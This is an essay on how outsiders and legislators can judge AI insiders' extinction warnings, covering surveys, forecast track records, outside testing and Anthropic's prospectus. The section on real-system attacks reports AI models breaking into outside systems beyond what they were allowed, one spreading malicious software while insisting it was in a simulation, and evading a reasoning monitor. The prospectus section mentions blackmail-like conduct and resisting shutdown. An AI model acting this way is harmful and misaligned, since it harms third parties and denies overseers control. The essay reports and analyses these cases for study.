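Hiring and resignations also affect what a listener hears. A company might have 300 worried employees and 700 calm ones. If 20 percent of the worried and 5 percent of the calm left each year, and the company replaced nobody, about 154 worried and 600 calm employees would remain after three years. The worried share would have fallen from 30 to 20 percent without anyone changing their mind. If many of those who left joined a competitor, the worried share there may rise.

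Something similar might explain why a larger share of Anthropic's staff signed the letter than of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's employees may just have felt safer signing because their chief executive had signed. A journalist could learn more by also asking former employees, and by asking the same people again a year later.

### What surveys add

Surveys can reach researchers who would never sign a letter. The 2023 survey with a median extinction estimate of 5 percent came from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a total of 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15 percent. (Only some of them answered that particular question.)

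The people who didn't reply may think differently from those who did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective. Half of respondents put the chance at 5 percent or more. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only a third of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. AI Impacts says it worked hard to limit this bias, but no one can be sure how well it succeeded.

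Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Nolan reported in September that in the group's 2022 survey, the typical researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but a 10 percent chance that it would do so because humans lost control of it. The second figure shouldn't be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The figures are therefore useful only as rough signs of concern.

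A newer survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues was 53 percent larger than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but its response rate was only 4 percent. AI Impacts makes this comparison to defend its own survey, but the low response rate is still a weakness. A larger sample doesn't fix it if the same kind of person keeps declining to answer.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 of them (about 10 percent) responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people could control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to act on goals of its own and resist control. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

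| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI that beats the best human scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

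Field concludes from this that explaining the concepts better would help. That may be right, but people's views on AI risk could also affect whether they learn the concepts. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who find the subject silly don't learn its vocabulary. Few astronomers could define astrology's technical terms, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Still, a researcher who has never encountered the main argument for a danger can't have considered and rejected it, so their lack of concern deserves less weight than that of a critic who knows the argument well.

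The survey provides little evidence about safety researchers as a group. They made up only 9 percent of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also based. Their agreement with each other is therefore far from independent.

Trained forecasters are much less worried. In 2022 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Superforecasters have less at stake than AI employees, but most also know less about AI. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out.

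Hubinger's estimate for a single decade is thus at least 25 times the superforecasters' estimate for most of a century. Insiders, academics and forecasters differ in what they know and in how they might be biased, so anything they agree on is better supported than one group's opinion. *Value of independence between experts* (2024) similarly argues that a group of experts is less likely to accept a false hypothesis if its members bring a wider range of critical viewpoints. Most people in these groups accept that the risk from AI deserves serious attention, but they don't agree even roughly on its size.

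### Experts who change their minds

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought it would take at least 30 to 50 years for AI to become more intelligent than people. Yoshua Bengio also became much more worried that year and told the BBC that he felt lost about his life's work.

In *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, Bennington (2020) argues that an expert's change of mind can carry more weight than the same opinion from someone who always held it, if the change looks like a response to evidence and the expert doesn't seem to have been biased toward the new view. One of his examples is the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted climate science before coming to accept that humans were the main cause of global warming.

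Hinton and Bengio seem to meet both conditions fairly well. They had spent decades developing the technology they now feared, so their pride and reputations should have made them slow to call it dangerous. They also pointed to the abilities of new language models, which other people could examine.

But their conversions weren't independent. They had known each other for decades and were reacting to the same few models. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, saw those models too and wasn't persuaded. Suppose again that a skeptic has a 30 percent chance of coming to believe in the danger if it is real and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. Each conversion then has a ratio of 15, and LeCun's refusal to convert has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or 0.71. For a listener who starts at 5 percent, the results are

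independent conversions: 15 × 15 × 0.71 = 160, or 89 percent

one convert simply followed the other: 15 × 0.71 = 10.7, or 36 percent

The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but an outsider can't tell where. Though the numbers are illustrative, they show how much a listener assumes by counting "two of the three godfathers of AI" as two separate pieces of evidence.

Some conversions deserve little extra weight. Bennington discusses Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who became known for suggesting that an object in the solar system might be an alien craft. Loeb risked his reputation among colleagues, which could be a sign that he had good evidence, but he also gained a lot of attention. Converts to or from AI doom can gain attention too. People may also convert because the mood in their field has changed.

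A long-held belief is sometimes better evidence than a change of mind. Someone who expected today's models ten years ago, and said so despite ridicule, correctly predicted progress that the convert did not expect. Hinton says he misjudged how fast AI would improve, which is a small reason to doubt his new timelines as well.

### Informed dissent

The most useful dissenters know the arguments for catastrophe and take AI's abilities seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" technologies. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

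Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed this position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of change will depend more on people and organizations than on what the models can do. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone speeds up testing too. They criticize both people who want to protect every existing institution from AI and people who assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They attribute the second view to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's fiercest critics.

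Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI improving itself seriously enough to test it. Most such tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has made rapid progress on those. They see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test with better models, so anyone could see if their view turned out to be wrong.

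Their argument is largely about how institutions adopt technology, a subject on which AI engineers have no special authority. It doesn't depend on knowing what is inside an unreleased model, so it is a good answer to the claim that outsiders would agree with insiders if they had seen what insiders have seen.

But slow adoption is little protection against AI that acts without permission. A hospital has to decide to use a new AI system, but Hugging Face never decided to let OpenAI's models into its computers. Kapoor and colleagues might reply that this is why they want society to become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense. The incident supports them, since Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself.

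These dissenters also have stakes. They announced their position while launching a research organization built on it, and they would lose standing if AI suddenly overcame the obstacles they describe. Goldman's condition applies to them too. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote both essays, so the later one mostly develops the same opinion. Nathan Lambert's agreement that human organizations will slow AI down probably adds more evidence, because he bases it on his own experience building language models.

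## What can already be checked about insiders' claims?

Evan Hubinger's forecast of extinction will never have a result that anyone can look up, as Kapoor's test of AI researchers does. But the forecast depends on smaller claims about what AI systems can do and how they behave, and people outside the companies have begun to check some of those.

The argument that people could lose control of AI has roughly four links:

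1. AI systems quickly become far more capable.
2. Some of them take harmful actions that nobody wanted.
3. Safeguards fail to stop them.
4. The harm grows into a catastrophe.

(A terrorist who used AI to design a virus could cause a catastrophe by another route, in which the AI does exactly what its user wants.)

A listener can estimate the chance of each link, assuming that the earlier ones hold, and multiply the results. Someone fairly skeptical might start with

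0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent

If new evidence raises the figure for capabilities to 90 percent and the figure for harmful actions to 80 percent, the total becomes 2.9 percent. Someone who accepts the same evidence but puts the last figure at 50 percent instead of 10 gets 14 percent, which is five times as high, even though the two people could agree about every measurement anyone has made.

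### Forecasts that have come due

When an insider attaches a date to a prediction, readers can later check whether it came true. The table scores some well-known AI forecasts, including a few by people who didn't work for AI companies at the time.

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | AI does well on some kinds of scan, but hospitals want more radiologists than ever | Miss |
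| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021: popular chatbots, and training runs costing over $100 million | Both had arrived by 2023 | Hit |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI will match experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 | Meta's Cicero came close in 2022 | Too slow |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI propaganda and censorship will split the internet into ideological territories | It hasn't split to anything like that extent | Miss |
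| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve | Over 80 percent at Anthropic itself by June 2026 | Too fast |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3 percent chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Two companies' models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 | Miss |
| AI specialists, 2022: 8.6 percent chance of the same | As above | Miss |

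Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists immediately. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This narrower claim has held up better. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found 29 percent more breast cancers than the usual method and needed 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. But radiologists still did the rest of the readings, and they also advise doctors and perform procedures, hospital work that Hinton understood much less well than the software.

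Amodei's forecast went wrong in a similar way. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. Yet according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's share sale, the company's own research institute put the figure at "more than 80 percent" of the code merged at Anthropic the following June. The two statements may rest on different ways of counting. Still, Anthropic was the company best placed to make the forecast come true, and it seems to have been months late, with most other companies further behind.

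Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is the most impressive record in the table. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, without access to unreleased models. But readers know about it partly because its predictions held up well, and nobody has collected all the scenarios that other people wrote that year.

His later scenario, *AI 2027*, is harder to score. Early in 2026, he and his colleagues graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By then they expected the most dramatic events to come later than 2027. They changed their minds again in November, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution to this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. They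 admitted that even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given such a large speedup less than a 4 percent chance.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) reached nearly the opposite verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, after comparing the scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real work inside those companies. By those figures, the scenario's task lengths at an 80 percent success rate were more than 100 times too long. *AI 2027* therefore looks too cautious on one measure and far too optimistic about AI's abilities on another, so someone can make its forecasters look good or bad by choosing which measure to quote.

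Tournaments leave less room for this, because the organizers write the questions and the scoring rules in advance. One common rule subtracts the squared error from 1, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.75. On the Olympiad question, the results were

superforecasters: 1 − (1 − 0.023)² = 0.05

AI specialists: 1 − (1 − 0.086)² = 0.16

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that both groups had underestimated how likely the actual results were on four tests of AI's abilities. On average, superforecasters had given those results a 9.7 percent chance and specialists 24.6 percent, both far below even odds.

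People who worry about AI have underestimated it too. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14. A month later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Such misses should be rare if worried forecasters were systematically exaggerating what AI could do.

### Does a good record on capabilities carry over?

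Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence available to a non-expert. But Huang, in *Track Records*, uses a computer simulation to show that even complete and accurate records can mislead. The simulated scientists repeatedly toss the same biased coin to estimate how often it lands heads, and each can see exactly how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists use these records to judge each other but form their beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, they also partly adopt the beliefs of those with the best records.

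Adopting others' beliefs made the group less accurate. It also made being sought after a worse sign that a scientist was right, because the group settled too early on a few people's opinions. Something like this could happen among AI forecasters, many of whom read Kokotajlo. His 2021 scenario is therefore better evidence of his skill than his agreement with other forecasters in 2026, since they may have copied him or they may all have relied on the same source. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new dates.

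Track records are also more informative in Huang's simulation than in the AI debate, because the scientists' records concern the same coin they are trying to understand. A forecaster who was right about chatbots now has to answer a different question, whether AI will kill everyone.

The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because the same people answered both kinds of question. A listener who trusted the two groups equally would average their median estimates of extinction by 2100, 3 percent for the specialists and 0.4 percent for the superforecasters, and get 1.7 percent. The specialists gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If skill carried over completely, the listener should now give the specialists 79 percent of the weight:

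0.79 × 3 + 0.21 × 0.4 = 2.5 percent

If it didn't carry over at all, the listener's estimate would stay at 1.7 percent. Even a perfect record on capabilities could only raise that estimate to the specialists' 3 percent, which is still well below Hubinger's figure.

The institute has so far found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the questions that had resolved and how worried they were about extinction. This isn't surprising, because whether AI leads to extinction also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond, and Hinton and Amodei both made wrong forecasts when the outcome depended on workplaces as well as software. Insiders' records justify giving weight to their predictions about the next generation of models, but much less to their predictions about what the world will do with it.

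### What outside testers have found

METR gives AI models tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR's data showed the figure doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

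This strongly supports the claim that AI is quickly becoming more capable. But a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an employee does in three or four days, because METR measures the horizon on tasks with answers it can check. In the same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed about 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. That was double the share in March, but the tasks were far shorter than 27 hours. OpenAI's figure is easier to believe because the company was about to sell shares and would presumably have liked a more impressive one.

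METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Nathan Lambert's view that AI will speed up research without taking it over, although models have been improving on such tasks too.

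METR publishes its methods and much of its data, so outsiders can look for mistakes. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of its tests, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how such uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, a horizon reported as 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

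In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found a different problem. For these systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who saw only a smooth curve on a chart could easily miss this. Neither critic works for an AI company, and neither found that the rapid growth was an illusion.

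METR is fairly independent of the companies. It says it has taken no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. It has also helped companies write their safety policies, and some of its staff have been worried about AI for years. None of this matters much when METR tests a public model, since others can test it too.

Some of METR's checks require a company's permission. METR spent months with access to confidential information to produce its estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. It gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and attributed most of the increase to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could say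 what kind of evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, much as they would have to trust an insider's, although METR has no shares to sell. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relied mostly on the same report when he wrote that "we are running out of time" in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so his warning adds little evidence beyond it.

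The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government and sells nothing. In December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports its tests of whether two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated company network. Both models succeeded without human help in every completed run, and the newer model's median cost was $168. The institute had strengthened the network's defenses and hadn't deliberately left a way in. No model had beaten even its small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

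The test had no human defenders, the models' usual safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real company with an alert security team might do better. The result shows that AI can do serious damage if someone tells it to. The testers told the models to attack, so the result doesn't show whether AI would attack anyone unasked. It also doesn't show that the usual safeguards would fail, because they were off.

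The institute relies on companies to lend it models without safeguards, and the British government signed partnership agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. If those ties affect the institute's reports, they probably make them gentler on the companies. By Calvert's reasoning, an alarming result from the institute deserves more weight than a reassuring one.

### When models attacked real systems

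Some of the best evidence that models take harmful actions nobody wanted comes from accidents. On July 30, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The testers had asked the models to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given them access.

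Anthropic first said that the models had apparently mistaken the internet for part of the simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. In a longer assessment, Anthropic described how one model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

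This correction is believable because it makes the company look worse, but it is also a reason to be careful with any company's first account of an accident. The July search had missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found only while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no other incidents as serious. Outsiders can't repeat that search, but Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents.

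The incidents support a weaker claim than the argument that AI threatens human extinction requires. The testers had asked for a cyberattack and hadn't said which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. One model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, though it continued in most reruns. A critic can reasonably call this recklessness in carrying out an assignment. A defender can reply that such recklessness would be enough to cause a disaster in a much more powerful system, and that a developer who can't prevent these milder failures shouldn't expect to prevent severe ones.

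In a test imitating the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two successors did so roughly 30 percent of the time. But the successors attacked only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the test can't show how they would treat a real target.

Anthropic's own tests of its safeguards also gave mixed results. The company says that monitors it has since installed, which can block a model while it is working, reliably catch this behavior. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the behavior as causing no real harm.

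### Anthropic's prospectus as testimony

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages were about risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section ran to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's.

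A prospectus seems to be the kind of evidence a skeptical listener needs, because lying in one is legally risky. Anthropic filed its prospectus under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over a false statement of an important fact, or over an omission that makes the rest misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A deliberate lie can also be a crime. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that this legal risk separates the prospectus from years of public warnings that had little downside for Anthropic and helped its brand.

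But under the same law, companies risk little by listing a danger. Investors who lose money can sue if the company left a danger out, but hardly anyone sues over a listed danger that never happened. Courts also tend to reject complaints about an optimistic forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. Cautious lawyers therefore include almost anything that might go wrong. The SEC doesn't vouch for these warnings either, and the cover carries a notice that the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

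Both readings are right, but they apply to different sentences. The threat of a lawsuit makes reports of past events more reliable, but adds very little reliability to statements about what could happen. The table separates these two kinds of statement, using passages quoted or described by Mills, Nolan and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

| Subject | Reported as fact | Described as possible |
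|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | Four models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. One became an administrator and looked at someone's personal information. | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". |
| Resisting control | AI models, including Anthropic's, have acted in ways that resemble blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. | AI could try to manipulate people. |
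| Safeguards | Some have already failed to stop misuse or misbehavior. | They may fail again, and capabilities may advance faster than safety measures. |
| AI building AI | Models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of the research, including safety research. | Misbehaving models could undermine that work or escape the company's controls. |
| Weapons | The most capable models have shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. | Misuse in biology could do even more harm than cyberattacks have. |
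| Human survival | People inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns. | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". |

A non-expert can give the middle column considerable weight. Anthropic had little reason to invent break-ins by its own products, and the affected organizations could contradict a false account. The company had already announced three of the four incidents in July, so the prospectus, where errors carry a stricter penalty, mainly confirmed them.

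Anthropic has more to gain from its statements about AI building AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's S-1 filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it can't do so. Investors who believe models already do much of the research may pay more for the shares. METR's assessment is useful because it supports the claim without relying on what the company tells investors.

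The line about human survival is much weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The only fact it gives investors is that some people have raised concerns, which anyone who had read Hubinger's posts already knew. It gives no probability, although Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Suppose the sentence had a 95 percent chance of appearing if Anthropic's leaders took the danger seriously, and an 80 percent chance if they didn't, because lawyers would insist on it. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, so a reader who was 50 percent sure that the leaders were sincere should now be 54 percent sure. The reader has learned almost nothing about whether the leaders are right about the danger.

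Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, because it mentions extinction only briefly and doesn't present it as the company's own view. If Anthropic used talk of doom mainly to attract investors, one would expect bolder claims in the document that investors read most carefully. But lawyers tone down everything in a prospectus, so this is only modest evidence against the marketing theory.

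Readers can also check whether something described as possible has already happened. American courts have allowed investors to sue over such wording, as they did when Facebook described the misuse of users' data as a mere possibility after it had occurred. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is roughly double the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared that wording with METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. METR's range starts at 1.3, which is short of a doubling, so Cotra could be wrong. Anthropic has the evidence that would settle the question but removed most of it from the public version of METR's report.

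## What should policymakers and citizens do while the question is open?

Legislators may have to vote on AI laws long before anyone publishes the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. They can often agree on how to vote without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, because a measure's value also depends on how much it would help and what burdens it would impose.

### When a measure is worth its cost

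Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss of L. A measure that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

Suppose the loss would be $1 trillion and the measure removes a tenth of the risk, so r is 0.1. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worth taking only when p is above 1 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 10 percent should support it, and someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should oppose it. If it costs $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.05 percent, and both people should support it even though their estimates differ a hundredfold.

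A low price isn't enough by itself. If the $50 million removed only 1 percent of the risk, p would have to be above 0.5 percent to justify the spending, and the more skeptical person should vote no. Two legislators who can't agree on p may make more progress by discussing r. For example, they can use their experience with inspections to judge whether inspectors would find a hidden test result.

Measures that produce evidence can also improve later decisions. A legislator who puts p at 0.5 percent would oppose the $1 billion measure. Suppose a test of the most advanced models has an 80 percent chance of an alarming result if the danger is real and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. An alarming result would raise the legislator's estimate to 3.9 percent, making the measure worth about $2.9 billion more than it costs. The chance of that result is about 10 percent, so the test is worth up to roughly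 $300 million.

But the same test would be useless to people whose votes it couldn't change. A legislator who starts at 10 percent would still be at 2.4 percent after a reassuring result, and one who starts at 0.1 percent would reach only 0.8 percent after an alarming result. Before paying for a test, a committee could ask its members which results would change their votes.

### Tiny probabilities and costly precautions

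The rule gives strange advice when the loss is enormous. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could put L a million times higher. The $1 billion measure would then be worth taking if p were above 1 in 100 million, and nobody can tell a probability that small from zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in "Pascal's Mugging", a story in which an unarmed mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. The mugger can always make up for Pascal's doubt by promising more.

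Arguments like the mugger's can support opposite policies. There is also some tiny chance that slowing AI down would leave humanity without a defense against an engineered plague. Nobody can say which chance is larger, so the rule can't be used to choose between the policies. A legislator can reasonably ignore a danger if the only argument for it is that nobody can rule it out.

AI catastrophe isn't in that category. Even the superforecasters' median estimate, a 0.4 percent chance of extinction by 2100, is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. Governments already guard against accidents of similar likelihood. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and such damage would do far less harm than extinction. The $50 million measure also passed with a loss of $1 trillion, so the case for it didn't depend on counting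 future generations. A proposal that passes only when L is astronomical deserves much more suspicion.

The other common objection is that precautions harm people too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and that most of the cost to society came from deaths caused by air pollution. Slowing AI could similarly cause deaths by delaying medicines. Those deaths belong in C, and including them can change the answer. With the numbers above, a pause that cost $20 billion in total would be worthwhile only if p were above 20 percent, so even someone who puts p at 10 percent should oppose it.

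A precaution can also increase the risk, which makes r negative. For example, if only the most careful companies stopped, the most careless might take the lead. This objection is a good reason to examine each measure separately, but it barely applies to measures that delay nothing, such as letting an employee talk to a regulator.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he accepted the danger from AI but thought the bill was the wrong response. In his veto message, he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53.

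### What legislators can demand

Citizens have to judge an insider's warning mostly from what the insider and the company choose to say, but a legislature can question people under oath, demand documents, pay for independent tests and protect employees who come forward.

An oath helps most when the questions are about facts. A witness asked for a judgment can just state a belief, as the tobacco executive Thomas Sandefur did about nicotine, and an AI executive asked "Is your model safe?" will do the same. A committee would learn more by asking which tests the model failed, when it failed them, and who decided to continue.

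In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips that had reached China through the company Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he hadn't known about the diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg, and later accused him of lying to Congress. Records of shipments and inspections could help show who is right. Senators were already discussing subpoenas (legally binding demands for testimony or documents) for Nvidia's board.

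A committee could use the same power to test whether AI warnings are marketing, by demanding the messages executives sent each other about extinction before they warned the public. Officials can also read documents that a company has good reason to hide from competitors, including the evidence missing from METR's public report, and publish only their conclusions.

Senator Adam Schiff (2026), who calls himself "far from an expert", argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that a law should require independent monitors inside every AI company. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made a similar demand in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups said the leaders couldn't rely on voluntary commitments that reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

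Who chooses and pays the monitors matters as well. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. An auditor hired by the company it checks may hesitate to report bad news for fear of losing its business. In Dyck's study, half of the auditors who exposed corporate frauds soon lost the client. A government could reduce that pressure by assigning the auditors itself and charging the companies a fee.

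### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

Outside inspectors still need to know where to look, and employees can often tell them. The thirteen current and former employees who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish critics by withholding money they have already earned.
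2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns publicly too, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that employees should use the anonymous channel first once an adequate one exists, but wanted them to stay free to go public until then. The letter covers forecasts as well as misconduct. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future.

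Legal protections for employees who speak out are of some use to listeners whichever AI danger turns out to matter most, because they make employees' silence more informative. That holds even if Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was right to complain in *The Open Letter* that the signatories dwelt on these protections and neglected AI's effects on society.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a company has hidden a dangerous test result, and that ten employees would know if it had. Assume that the employees decide separately whether to speak and never raise false alarms. If each has only a 5 percent chance of speaking up about a real danger, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten would stay silent, so their silence lowers the reader's estimate only to 3.1 percent. If whistleblower protection raises each employee's chance of speaking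 up to 30 percent, their silence lowers the estimate to 0.15 percent.

Because protected employees risk less by speaking out, their warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than Daniel Kokotajlo's was when he risked $1.7 million. That drawback seems worth accepting to hear from the many people who can't afford to do what he did.

### Which warnings the law protects

The letter asked for voluntary promises. California and the European Union have since given some AI whistleblowers legal protection, and a proposal in Congress would do the same.

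| Law | Status | What it covers | Does a forecast qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Breaches of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Yes, if it concerns a danger of that kind from the company's own activities |
| EU AI Act | Whistleblower protection in force since August 2026 | Breaches of the Act | Only if a breach has happened or is very likely |
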